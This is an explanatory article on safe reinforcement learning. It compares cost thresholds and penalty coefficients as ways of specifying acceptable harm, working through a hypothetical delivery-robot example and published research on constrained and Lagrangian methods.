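# Cost thresholds and penalty coefficients in safe reinforcement learning: which is easier for people to specify

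## Two ways to tell an agent how much harm is acceptable

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. It scores the results of a program's actions and shifts the program towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning deals with behaviour that scores well but also does damage, such as a factory robot working fast and hitting people. Designers often can't require zero damage, because a robot that must never risk a collision may have to stay in its dock. They therefore need a way to specify how much damage is acceptable.

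A designer can tell an agent how much harm is acceptable by setting either a cost threshold or a penalty coefficient. A cost threshold is the largest average amount of harm that the designer will accept. A penalty coefficient is the number by which the training procedure multiplies the harm before subtracting it from the score. Since 2019, researchers who train neural networks this way have disagreed about which of the two is easier for a person to set.

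### Policies, rewards and costs

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is everything it acts on. *Part 1*, the introductory chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. The rule may be deterministic, or it may assign probabilities to actions. After each action the agent receives a number from the environment, called the reward. The sum of rewards over one run of the task (an episode) is the return. Because the environment and often the policy involve chance, one policy can produce many different returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J_R(π), which is the average over everything that might happen under π. Some versions count later rewards for less than earlier ones, but the examples below use plain sums.

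A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that the environment emits when something unwanted happens. The simplest kind is an indicator cost, which is 1 at a step where a named event occurs and 0 otherwise. Indicator costs are the default in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, where the events include driving into a hazard zone or knocking over a vase. Costs add up over an episode as rewards do, and their average total is the expected cost, J_C(π). With an indicator cost, J_C(π) is the average number of steps per episode on which an unwanted event occurs.

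### A cap or a weight

With a threshold d, the designer's instruction reads:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the aim is to find the best feasible policy. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds step by step. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The definition is usually credited to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it in much the same form. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets minimums on several reward functions instead of maximums on costs, but flipping the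 signs turns one version into the other.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that accompanied Safety Gym, calls the threshold d "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning that a person sets it before training and it is not learned. Safety Gym supplies cost signals but no thresholds, because Ray and colleagues think the system's human designer should choose the threshold. In their own experiments they set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could make unsafe contact on an average of 2.5 per cent of steps and still meet the threshold.

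An agent that meets a cap on expected cost will still exceed that cap in some episodes. Ray and colleagues list stricter constraints: a limit on the probability that total cost passes some level, a limit on the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, and a separate limit for every state. Their experiments use the cap on expected cost.

With a penalty coefficient λ (the Greek letter lambda), the instruction has no condition in it:

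maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π).

With a penalty coefficient λ, every policy is allowed, and harm only lowers its score. The penalty can also be subtracted at every step, so that the agent receives reward minus λ times cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that methods built for problems without constraints can train on this combined signal directly. A threshold is measured in units of cost, such as collisions, whereas a coefficient is measured in units of reward per unit of cost because it converts cost into reward.

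### The delivery robot

Suppose an operator can train a delivery robot to follow any of five policies, from very cautious to reckless. For each policy, the table lists the robot's collisions and earnings over 1,000 operating hours and the values of d and λ that would lead to that policy.

| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 hours | Earnings (thousand dollars) | Thresholds d that select it | Coefficients λ that select it (thousand dollars per collision) |
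|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | from 0 to just under 2 | above 10 |
| B | 2 | 60 | from 2 to just under 5 | between 4 and 10 |
| C | 5 | 72 | from 5 to just under 10 | between 1.6 and 4 |
| D | 10 | 80 | from 10 to just under 20 | between 0.4 and 1.6 |
| E | 20 | 84 | 20 or more | below 0.4 |

Suppose the operator sets d = 5. This rules out policies D and E, which collide too often. Of the remaining three, C earns the most.

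Now suppose the operator sets λ = 2 instead, which takes two thousand dollars off the score for every collision. The scores of A to E come to 40, 56, 62, 60 and 44, and C wins again. Other coefficients would have done as well. C beats D whenever 72 − 5λ is larger than 80 − 10λ, which means whenever λ is above 1.6. It beats B whenever 72 − 5λ is larger than 60 − 2λ, which means whenever λ is below 4. Between those two values A and E are never in contention, so any λ in the range yields the same robot as d = 5. (At exactly 1.6 or exactly 4 there is a tie.)

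The cap and the weight both favor C, but for different reasons. Under the cap, D's extra eight thousand dollars in earnings and B's three fewer collisions make no difference. Ray and colleagues rank trained agents similarly, placing any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Under the weight, every collision costs the same two thousand dollars, and high enough earnings can make up for any number of collisions.

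### Letting training find the weight

A designer who has chosen d can let training set λ, usually with a Lagrangian method. The method's objective is J_R − λ(J_C − d), reward minus a penalty for cost above the threshold. For any given λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises this objective also maximises J_R − λJ_C. Training improves the policy against the current λ, measures its cost, and then updates λ. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives the standard update: the new λ equals the old λ plus η(J_C − d), or zero if that sum is negative, where η is a small step size. λ rises while the agent exceeds the threshold, so cost weighs more heavily, and falls when cost is below the threshold, so the agent can pursue more reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, describes the same loop with a self-driving car that pays a fine per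 collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

On the delivery robot, the loop takes three rounds. Let d = 5, η = 0.1 and λ = 0 at the start. With no penalty the best policy is E, whose 20 collisions exceed the threshold by 15, so λ rises to 1.5. D is now best, scoring 65 to C's 64.5, but its ten collisions are five too many, so λ rises to 2. C is then best, and its five collisions equal the threshold, so λ stops changing. Training is less tidy in practice, because the policy is a neural network and λ changes before the network has finished adapting to the previous value. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found that cost and penalty swung up and down throughout training, and proposed a modified update to damp the swings.

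The λ in this loop is called a multiplier. It enters the score in the same way as a coefficient, but training works out its value from d, whereas a person fixes a coefficient before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with a step size of zero for λ, so that λ never leaves its starting value. Some papers mix the two terms. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses "fixed multiplier" for a number that its experimenters set by hand, which is a coefficient in the terms used here. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price, the reward to be gained by loosening the threshold by one unit of cost.

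### What "easier to specify" can mean

The delivery robot example makes both methods look easier than they are, because its operator has the table. Anyone who could see all five rows would pick one directly and need neither d nor λ. In real training, nobody starts with the table, and each run reveals roughly one row, the policy that the chosen number led to. The designer has to choose a number while most of the consequences are still unknown. "Easier" can then mean at least four things, which papers tend to conflate. Ramirez and colleagues, for instance, make claims in all four senses in one argument for constraints.

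One of the two numbers may be easier to understand before any training. An operator setting a threshold has to picture what five collisions per 1,000 hours would be like for the people on the pavement. Setting a penalty requires understanding what it would commit the firm to if the robot gave up to two thousand dollars of earnings to avoid one collision. A questionnaire could test how well people understand each number, without using a robot.

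A cap may also be easier because it takes fewer attempts to produce the intended behaviour. Suppose the operator wants at most five collisions but has to set a weight. A first guess of λ = 1 yields D, with ten collisions. A second guess of λ = 5 yields B, which is safer than the operator asked for and earns $12,000 less than C. A third guess of λ = 3 yields C. A cap of 5 would have needed one run, provided that the training method hits its caps. But the number of attempts depends on what the operator had in mind. An operator who starts from the belief that each collision does $2,000 worth of damage can set λ = 2 at the first attempt, but would have to guess which cap to set.

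A number is easier to live with if it stays right when conditions change. If delivery fees double, every earnings figure in the table doubles while the collisions stay the same. A threshold of 5 still selects C, but a coefficient of 2 now selects D, and the robot has ten collisions instead of five. An operator who meant "no more than five" would say that the coefficient is out of date. One who meant "two thousand dollars per collision, whatever the business is worth" would say that the switch to D is right, and that the threshold now prevents deliveries worth more than the harm they do.

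Last, other people, such as a regulator, an insurer or the next engineer on the project, may have to check the number. They may check whether the robot did what the number required or whether the number was sensible, and the two checks need different evidence. An inspector with the collision logs can compare the count with the cap. To judge whether a charge of two thousand dollars was sensible, the inspector would want repair bills and injury claims, and would need much the same evidence to judge whether five was a reasonable cap.

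A number can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. For example, everyone may understand a cap immediately, but the training method may still fail to meet it ten times in a row.

Researchers hold three positions on whether to use a threshold or a penalty coefficient. Some, including OpenAI in 2019, argue that a threshold states the outcome the designer wants, whereas a coefficient tells the designer little until the agent has been trained. Others argue that thresholds are just as arbitrary. They can cite *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which favors thresholds but concedes that intuition alone may not be enough to set one. A third group defends the coefficient, arguing that it is a price and that people know how to reason about prices.

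## The case that a threshold states intent and a weight does not

In the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning, with its thresholds on cost, as the standard way to state safety requirements. They also wanted designers to keep safety requirements separate from the description of the task. That separation doesn't by itself favor a threshold over a penalty coefficient, because a designer who sets a coefficient can also write the cost as a separate function. Ray and colleagues gave several other arguments for the threshold.

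### Why a designer cannot check a coefficient in advance

Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly because nobody can tell before training whether a coefficient is the right one. They write that, before running the algorithm, the designer has "no invertible map" between the desired level of safety and the correct coefficient. With such a map, the designer could calculate the right λ for five collisions, or the number of collisions a proposed λ would produce.

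The delivery robot has such a map, but the operator needs the table to construct it. The range of coefficients that selects policy C depends on how much reward the robot could earn at two, five and ten collisions, which the operator can find out only through training.

If the guessed penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, because a robot that never moves incurs no penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in one simulated four-legged robot, at coefficients of 1 and 5.

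An operator who sets d = 5 also lacks the table, so they will not know that the cap yields eight thousand dollars less than D. The argument works because it requires the designer to know the amount of harm beforehand, but not the earnings.

OpenAI's post on Safety Gym makes the same point in terms of outcomes: designers choose the outcome they want and leave the trade-off to the training algorithm. In the post's self-driving car example, if the designer fixes the fine for a collision in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Suppose that fast driving earns an extra $300 for every collision it adds. A $200 fine will not slow the car down, and a designer who chose $200 because it sounded severe will discover this after training the car. A designer who picks a collision rate still accepts a trade-off, since the car could always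 avoid more collisions by making fewer trips, but doesn't have to work out how much money avoiding a collision is worth.

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed coefficient doesn't account for harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. A threshold alone doesn't solve this problem. The Lagrangian loop on the delivery robot began with policy E, which had four times the permitted number of collisions. Achiam and colleagues designed their 2017 algorithm to keep every intermediate policy close to the threshold. But when Ray and colleagues ran it on 18 Safety Gym tasks, the average overshoot of its final policies was still 59 per cent of that of agents trained without a constraint. For the Lagrangian methods, the figure was 2 or 3 per cent. Safety during training seems to depend more on the algorithm than on whether the designer specifies a threshold or a coefficient.

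### What happens when the reward changes scale

A coefficient also depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the delivery firm's engineers start scoring earnings at 10 points per thousand dollars, perhaps because their software trains better with larger numbers, and nothing else changes. The five policies then earn 400, 600, 720, 800 and 840 points. If the operator leaves λ at 2, their scores after the penalty are 400, 596, 710, 780 and 800, so E wins and the robot has 20 collisions instead of five. A threshold of d = 5 still rules out D and E, and C still earns the most of the remaining policies.

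The operator could have prevented this by writing the coefficient with its units. A price of two thousand dollars per collision is 20 points per collision on the new scale, so λ must change from 2 to 20 to represent the same price, and λ = 20 selects C again. A threshold also depends on its units. If the engineers logged ten cost points for each collision, d = 5 would allow half a collision and select A.

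Writing down the units helps only if the reward has units that someone can name, and in research it often has none. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes the usual reward for a simulated humanoid as a combination of forward speed, a bonus for staying alive, and penalties for energy use and for the force of the feet on the floor, each with its own coefficient. It is hard to say what two units of that sum are worth, or how many to deduct for a collision. Tessler and colleagues list insensitivity to the scale of the reward among the advantages of their Lagrangian method, and note that fixed penalties lack it.

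Scale can still affect how long training takes under a threshold. On the new scale, the delivery robot's multiplier has to climb past 16 instead of 1.6. With the same step size of 0.1, this takes more than 25 updates, where two were enough before. If training runs long enough, the threshold still selects the same robot. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) investigated a way of weighting the objective to make Lagrangian training insensitive to reward scale.

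### Engineering practice and the saturation point

Ray and colleagues call constraints natural partly because of how other engineers approach safety. They describe making a system safe as reducing harm, in practice by keeping the system out of circumstances that lead to harm, called hazards. They cite a System Safety Society primer and NASA's general safety requirements but quote no numerical limit from either.

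Achiam's thesis explains that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers distinguish losses (harms that have happened), hazards (conditions likely to lead to losses) and risk (a combination of an incident's severity and frequency). They also write safety requirements, the conditions a system must meet before they consider its risks controlled. In Achiam's experience, most AI safety researchers did not know these concepts, and he presented his advocacy of constraints as a partial attempt to close that gap.

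The comparison supports stating a requirement as a threshold, a condition that a system either meets or fails. It gives weaker support to a threshold on expected cost, because a robot that is allowed some unsafe contact is not staying away from hazards. Allowing that contact requires a separate justification.

Ray and colleagues offer one argument in a short remark about what they call saturation. They claim that safety requirements generally have a point at which they are satisfied, and that lowering the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. The threshold marks that point. They see no standard equivalent in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents to balance several goals. A fixed coefficient has no such point either, because it penalizes every unit of cost equally. If five collisions were as good as none, a robot trained with λ = 5 would still follow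 policy B and give up $12,000 to prevent three collisions that made no difference.

Whether there is a saturation point depends on what the cost measures. A robot that already keeps two metres away from every pedestrian gains little by keeping three. Collisions are different, because the person hit in the third collision is hurt as badly as the person hit in the eighth. Ray and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the same paper, where they judge the safety of a training run by all of its costs, including those below the threshold, on the grounds that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If so, cost below the threshold still matters in Safety Gym, and d is the amount of harm the designer will tolerate. That is a reasonable use for a threshold, but it means that penalizing cost below d is not a flaw in a coefficient, since that cost is still harm.

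A designer who believes in a saturation point can build it into a penalty by charging only for cost above the threshold d. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a new constrained training method, describes such penalties, which are zero whenever the agent meets the threshold. The designer then has to choose both d and a coefficient.

### How the argument spread

The case began as a remark in a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues, most of which is about an algorithm. They wrote that for many applications it "can be more convenient" to specify a reward and constraints than to design behaviour through the reward alone, and gave the example of machines that work around people and ought to satisfy safety constraints.

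A year later, Tessler and colleagues added the practical objection that a coefficient that works well on one task can fail catastrophically on another, so designers have to search for a new one each time. In their experiments, λ = 0.1 kept motor torque under the limit on four of six simulated robots but not on the other two. Ray and colleagues then added the arguments about the missing map, the comparison with engineering and the saturation point.

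Much of the later writing repeats the earlier argument. Achiam's thesis reprints the 2019 version almost word for word before adding its account of engineering practice. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper, the Safety Gym paper and OpenAI's post, so a good part of the early case comes from one researcher and his co-authors. By 2023 some researchers no longer argued the point. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark paper, treats "safe RL" and "constrained RL" as synonyms in its abstract and moves on to comparing algorithms.

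Complaints about coefficients have also shifted towards the difficulty of enforcing a constraint someone has already set. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) repeats that suitable penalties are hard to choose, and *CSPO* adds a mathematical reason. If the penalty is a smooth function of the excess over the threshold, such as its square, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient grows without limit. Both papers describe difficulty in getting an agent to meet d, which is separate from whether d or λ is easier to choose when the designer has neither.

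### Meaning and accountability

Ramirez and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of the case. They write about deep learning in general and limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements, accepting that penalties may suit softer preferences. Their technical arguments include an example in which no coefficient gives the constrained solution and an experiment on tuning. Their other arguments are about what a threshold and a coefficient mean and who can hold a developer to them.

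They argue that a coefficient has no meaning on its own because it weighs one quantity against the objective and any other constraints. These may all have different units, so the designer has no obvious place to start. A threshold is in the same units as the thing it limits. The delivery firm could ask pedestrians whether five collisions per 1,000 hours is too many without telling them anything about its earnings.

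The effect of adjusting a coefficient is also hard to predict. For the delivery robot, raising λ from 4.5 to 9.5 changes nothing, because B is best throughout that range, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 halves the collisions. When there are several requirements, the designer has to choose their coefficients jointly but can write down the thresholds one at a time, although there may be no policy that meets them all.

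Ramirez and colleagues expect thresholds to carry over more naturally to new tasks and models. Ray and colleagues made a similar conjecture in 2019, when they responded to the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They argued that people can teach an agent costs by the same methods as rewards, and that learned costs should transfer better. For example, a cost for striking a human applies to assembling both widgets and doodads, while a reward for assembling widgets is little help with doodads. This argument supports having a separate cost function, but a designer could reuse that function with either a threshold or a coefficient.

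A threshold may keep its meaning across settings but require very different changes in behaviour. Tessler and colleagues gave all six of their simulated robots the same 25 per cent limit on motor torque. With no penalty, the two-legged Walker averaged 24.6 per cent and already met the limit, while the HalfCheetah averaged 37.8 per cent and had to change how it moved.

Some of the argument depends on the threshold being given. Ramirez and colleagues write that a badly chosen coefficient means solving the wrong problem, whereas a badly chosen step size for the multiplier only means solving the right problem poorly. This is true, but the designer uses the threshold, not the step size, to state how much harm is acceptable, and a badly chosen threshold also means solving the wrong problem. Ramirez and colleagues can set this aside because they mostly consider limits imposed from outside, such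 as the memory available on a device. Their comparison is less useful to a designer who has to choose the limit.

Their argument about accountability goes well beyond the 2019 papers, although OpenAI's post did suggest that governments might one day base standards on measurements of safety. A stated threshold is a claim about the trained system that others can check and contest. Loosening it visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a coefficient has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. Suppose an engineer at the delivery firm wants more revenue. Raising d from 5 to 10 means putting in writing that the robot may have ten collisions. Lowering λ from 2 to 1.5 produces the same ten collisions, but the records would contain a small change to a training setting.

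Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. Its developers allow a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. A similar example, about a language model that trades a few unsafe answers for helpfulness, is also hypothetical, so it remains unclear how often developers do this. A firm could also train with a coefficient but publish a limit of five collisions. Inspectors could then hold the firm to that limit, though nothing in the training would steer the robot towards meeting it. A threshold's strictness also depends on how the cost is defined. If an engineer stops counting light contacts as collisions, the robot can make more contact and still satisfy d = 5.

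### Which kind of "easier" each argument supports

The arguments fall under the four meanings of "easier" as follows.

| Meaning of "easier" | Arguments for the threshold | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand before training | It names an outcome (OpenAI) and shares the units of what it limits (Ramirez and colleagues) | Reasoning and examples |
| Fewer attempts | Nobody can check a coefficient before training (Ray and colleagues), and the effect of changing one is hard to predict (Ramirez and colleagues) | Training experiments |
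| Stays right when conditions change | The scale of the reward does not affect it (Tessler and colleagues), and coefficients rarely suit a new task (Tessler and colleagues; Ramirez and colleagues) | Arithmetic for scale, experiments for new tasks |
| Easier for others to check | It is a claim that others can test, and loosening it is visible (Ramirez and colleagues); engineers already write requirements this way (Achiam) | Hypothetical cases and engineering practice |

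The table has no row for the point about saturation because that point concerns which rule is right, and the right rule can still be hard to specify.

The first row is closest to the claim that thresholds state what people want, but it has the least evidence behind it. The experiments in these papers measure how agents and models respond to a number, not how well people understand it. Shared units also help only if people recognise what the cost measures. Five collisions is easy to picture, but Safety Gym's threshold of 25 refers to time steps on which a simulated robot is inside a marked circle or touching a vase. A designer may have no better idea of what 25 such steps amount to than of what a coefficient of 2 does.

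## The case that a threshold is as arbitrary as a weight

Some researchers who train with thresholds doubt that thresholds are any easier to choose than weights. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) describe penalty coefficients and constraint levels as the same kind of setting, which designers usually find through slow and expensive searches. In one of their examples, the designers of an image classifier know that it should still recognise a rotated or shifted object, but not how much of this tolerance will help, because that depends on the images and the model. A limit on the classifier's errors with rotated images is therefore no easier to pick than a weight on those errors.

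Critics can object that a threshold depends on how the designer measures cost, and that even after the units are settled, somebody has to justify the number.

### What a threshold depends on

Suppose the delivery firm's software used to record each collision once, but now records a cost of 1 at every time step while the robot is touching someone. Each collision lasts four steps. Policies A to E now have costs of 0, 8, 20, 40 and 80, so d = 5 rules out every policy but A. The firm earns $32,000 less than it would with C, although nobody decided to make the requirement stricter. λ = 2 also selects the wrong policy, B, because it now charges $8,000 per collision. The engineers can fix either number with arithmetic, by raising d to 20 or cutting λ to 0.5.

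The repair works because every collision lasts four steps. If a fast robot keeps going for ten steps after hitting someone and a cautious robot stops after one step, no single factor converts collisions into contact steps. The designer then has to decide whether to limit collisions or contact steps.

The length of a time step matters for the same reason. If the software checks for contact twice as often, each collision takes up eight steps, and a threshold of 20 selects B instead of C.

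Episode length changes the effect of the threshold but not of the coefficient. Suppose the firm goes back to counting collisions and cuts its training episodes from 1,000 hours to 100. Policy E now averages two collisions per episode, so every policy meets the threshold of d = 5, and the robot has 20 collisions per 1,000 hours. With λ = 2, policy C still scores highest, because earnings and collisions per episode both fall to a tenth of what they were.

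Discounting has much the same effect as shortening the episode. *CSPO* and *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training with several constraints at once, put their limits on discounted cost, in which each step counts for slightly less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on all the steps (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on) add up to 100. Ray and colleagues set their limit of 25, or 2.5 per cent of steps, on the plain sum. The same limit on cost discounted at 0.99 would allow contact on 25 per cent of steps, if contacts come at an even rate. Late harm would also barely count, since a contact at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

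The table starts from d = 5 and λ = 2, which both select C, and makes one change at a time.

| Change | d = 5 now selects | λ = 2 now selects | Values that keep the old meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings scored at ten points per thousand dollars | C | E | d = 5, λ = 20 |
| Cost counted per contact step, four per collision | A | B | d = 20, λ = 0.5 |
| Cost counted per contact step, eight per collision | A | A | d = 40, λ = 0.25 |
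| Episodes of 100 hours | E | C | d = 0.5, λ = 2 |
| Earnings and collisions discounted by 1 per cent per hour | E | C | d = 0.5, λ = 2 |

A threshold doesn't need to change when the reward scale does, and a coefficient can stay the same if the designer totals reward and cost over a different period. Both must be adjusted when the cost scale changes. A designer who writes "five collisions per 1,000 hours" or "two thousand dollars per collision" has already given most of the information needed for these conversions.

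A threshold of zero needs no conversion, because no collisions means no contact steps and no discounted cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit set at the lowest possible cost, commonly zero, a hard constraint, and any higher limit a soft one. For the delivery robot, a hard constraint means giving up more than half of what policy E earns. Designers who can't accept that loss need a positive threshold and a reason for choosing it.

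### How researchers chose their thresholds

Researchers seldom explain the thresholds in their published experiments. Ray and colleagues don't say why they chose d = 25. They used it for three robots and both difficulty levels, although the harder level has many more unsafe objects and unconstrained agents incur far more cost there. They also combined all the safety requirements into one total, so a step inside a hazard zone adds as much to it as a step spent touching a vase or pressing the wrong button. It would be hard to argue that 25 is an amount of harm anyone had decided to accept.

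In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues say that thresholds are hard to set by intuition. As an example, they report that Zhang and colleagues had to train an agent without constraints to learn the typical range of costs before picking their limits. The original paper, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), confirms this. In it, six simulated robots learn to walk under a speed limit, with speed as the cost. For each robot, Zhang and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent on a million samples and set the threshold at 50 per cent of the speed it reached. In an appendix, they also tried 25 and 75 per cent.

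The resulting thresholds range from 20.14 for the Humanoid to 151.99 for the HalfCheetah, so the HalfCheetah is allowed to go more than seven times as fast. Converting a threshold to a speed requires knowing the discount factor. The paper's pseudocode discounts cost at 0.99, and if the published thresholds use the same discount, 151.99 corresponds to an average speed of about 1.5 in the simulator's units.

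For the delivery robot, the same rule would allow 10 collisions, half the 20 caused by policy E, the most reckless one, and so would select D. If E had caused 40 collisions, the rule would have allowed 20. This kind of limit tests whether an algorithm can cut cost by a given fraction, but it loosens as the unconstrained robot gets more dangerous. It also can't be set without a training run, although the 2019 argument for thresholds was that a designer could choose one without training first. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues still recommend constraints as "a more natural way of quantifying safety requirements".

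Other thresholds look like round numbers. Zhang and colleagues' second set of tasks has robots run around a circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. They copied the layout, reward and cost function from Achiam and colleagues' 2017 paper, and set the limit at 50 without explaining it. *TraCeS* (2025), a paper on learning constraints from accept-or-reject labels, includes extra runs at a threshold of 50 to check that its method still works when the limit changes.

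This evidence is weaker than it may look. A simulated cheetah that runs too fast hurts nobody, so the researchers had no harm to weigh and needed only a limit that would make the task difficult. An operator whose system could injure real pedestrians might have a much firmer view of where to set the limit. Still, these papers do show that the field's best-known thresholds are not examples of people stating how much harm they will accept.

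### Limits that no policy can meet

A designer can also choose a threshold that no policy can meet. Hounie and colleagues point out that training with constraints may have no solution, whereas training without them always has one. Suppose the delivery firm's contracts rule out policy A because it makes too few deliveries. The safest remaining policy, B, has two collisions, so no policy meets a threshold of 1.

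In the Lagrangian loop, the robot would settle on B and exceed the threshold by one collision every round, so λ would rise by 0.1 each round without end. An operator watching λ rise could not be sure what was wrong, because λ also rises when the robot just needs longer to learn. Roy and colleagues warn that when a behaviour takes long to discover, the multiplier can grow very large and make training unstable.

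Theoretical papers often assume that some policy meets the threshold. *LOCU* makes this assumption and calls it standard. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines the Slater constant, which measures how much room a threshold leaves, as the threshold minus the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. For the delivery robot without policy A, the constant is 3 at d = 5, zero at d = 2 and negative at d = 1. To calculate it, the operator needs to know the safest policy's cost, but doesn't have that row of the table.

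Even a feasible threshold can be far more expensive than it looks. Tightening the robot's cap from 20 collisions to 10 costs $400 for each collision avoided. The figure rises to $1,600 from 10 to 5, $4,000 from 5 to 2, and $10,000 from 2 to 0. Hounie and colleagues illustrate the same pattern in their general case, where the performance lost per unit of tightening grows without bound as the limit approaches the point where no solution exists. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) warns that the effect of tightening or relaxing a constraint is hard to determine in advance. The missing-map objection to weights therefore applies to thresholds too, except that the unknown is lost earnings rather than collisions.

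A defender of thresholds can fairly reply that an impossible limit at least makes the failure visible. If an operator sets a limit of one collision and the robot has two, the operator can see from the logs that it failed. Setting λ = 20 also produces policy B and its two collisions, but the logs then contain no record that anyone wanted fewer. Many operators would rather know when the robot has fallen short of what they wanted.

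### Using the whole allowance

An agent that has met its threshold gains nothing by causing less harm, and the Lagrangian loop lowers the penalty coefficient whenever cost is below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents can follow the limit closely. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, four algorithms finished with average costs between 49.9 and 50.4, against a threshold of 50. Most final costs on the speed-limit tasks were also near the threshold, though the Humanoid's were between 15.8 and 19.2 under the four algorithms, below its limit of 20.14. In another test, they tried ten values of a training setting unrelated to the threshold. The average cost stayed at 50 or 51 per cent of the unconstrained agent's, while the average reward ranged from 53 to 73 per cent. This gives a designer control over the amount of harm, but it also means that the limit acts as a target.

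This is harmless if d is at the saturation point that Ray and colleagues described. If harm continues below d, the designer should expect all the harm that d permits.

Suppose the delivery robot could also use a sixth policy, which has three collisions and earns $71,900. Policy C has five collisions and earns $72,000. Under a cap of five collisions, training selects C, so two more people get hit for an extra $100. With λ = 2, the new policy scores 65.9 and C scores 62. Any coefficient above $50 per collision would rank the new policy above C.

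For costs such as collisions, few people would defend letting an agent use its full allowance, so this is a real defect of a bare threshold. The training objective does not penalize cost below the threshold, even though Ray and colleagues themselves count it when they compare agents. A designer can lower d to compensate, but then d is no longer the most harm that the designer would accept.

### Thresholds that bend

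Some researchers have responded by letting training adjust the threshold. Hounie and colleagues ask the designer for a nominal threshold, which is a first attempt, and for a function h(u) that gives the cost of relaxing the threshold by u. Training then looks for the relaxation at which a little more would cost as much as it gains. They call this point a resilient equilibrium, after the ecologists' term for systems that adapt to disruption. With one smooth constraint, the condition is

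h′(u) = λ(u),

where h′(u) is the price of the next unit of relaxation and λ(u) is the shadow price of the relaxed threshold.

Their algorithm adds a step to the Lagrangian loop. After training the model against the current multiplier, it relaxes the threshold further if the multiplier is above h′(u) and tightens it if the multiplier is below. It then updates the multiplier by comparing the cost with the relaxed threshold. The algorithm therefore relaxes a requirement more when meeting it would sacrifice more reward.

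Suppose the delivery firm starts with a nominal threshold of 2 and sets the cost of relaxing it by u at h(u) = u²/2, in thousands of dollars. Policy B needs no relaxation and scores 60. C needs a relaxation of 3, which costs 4.5, and scores 67.5 after subtracting that cost. D needs a relaxation of 8, which costs 32, and scores 48. C has the highest score, and the marginal cost of relaxation there is $3,000 per unit, which is within the range of penalty coefficients that selects C.

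The nominal threshold now matters much less. With the same h, any nominal threshold from 0 to 5 leads to policy C, whereas strict caps in that range select A, B or C. Hounie and colleagues likewise report solutions that are less sensitive to the original specification. But the choice of h matters a great deal. If the firm sets h(u) = u²/10 and starts again from 2, policy D wins with a score of 73.6 to C's 71.1, and it causes twice as many collisions as C.

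The function h penalizes harm above the nominal threshold. Hounie and colleagues show that if h is linear, their method is equivalent to a fixed penalty, as long as the solution doesn't fall below the nominal threshold. They correctly note that a curved h is not equivalent to a fixed weight, because the final multiplier also depends on how hard the requirement is to meet. But a designer who didn't know the right threshold must still decide how heavily to penalize exceeding it. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies the method to a different kind of model and uses a quadratic h with a weight β. The relaxation then equals λ/β, so it depends on a β that someone has to choose.

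Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents. They note that designers often don't know the right thresholds before training and can't check whether a given set is feasible. Their algorithms search for the policy and the thresholds together, and they prove that the search converges. The search can tighten a loose threshold as well as relax a strict one. Because the relaxation cost falls as the threshold tightens, the objective rewards going below the nominal limit. This eases the problem of agents using their full allowance of harm, again by attaching a penalty to harm.

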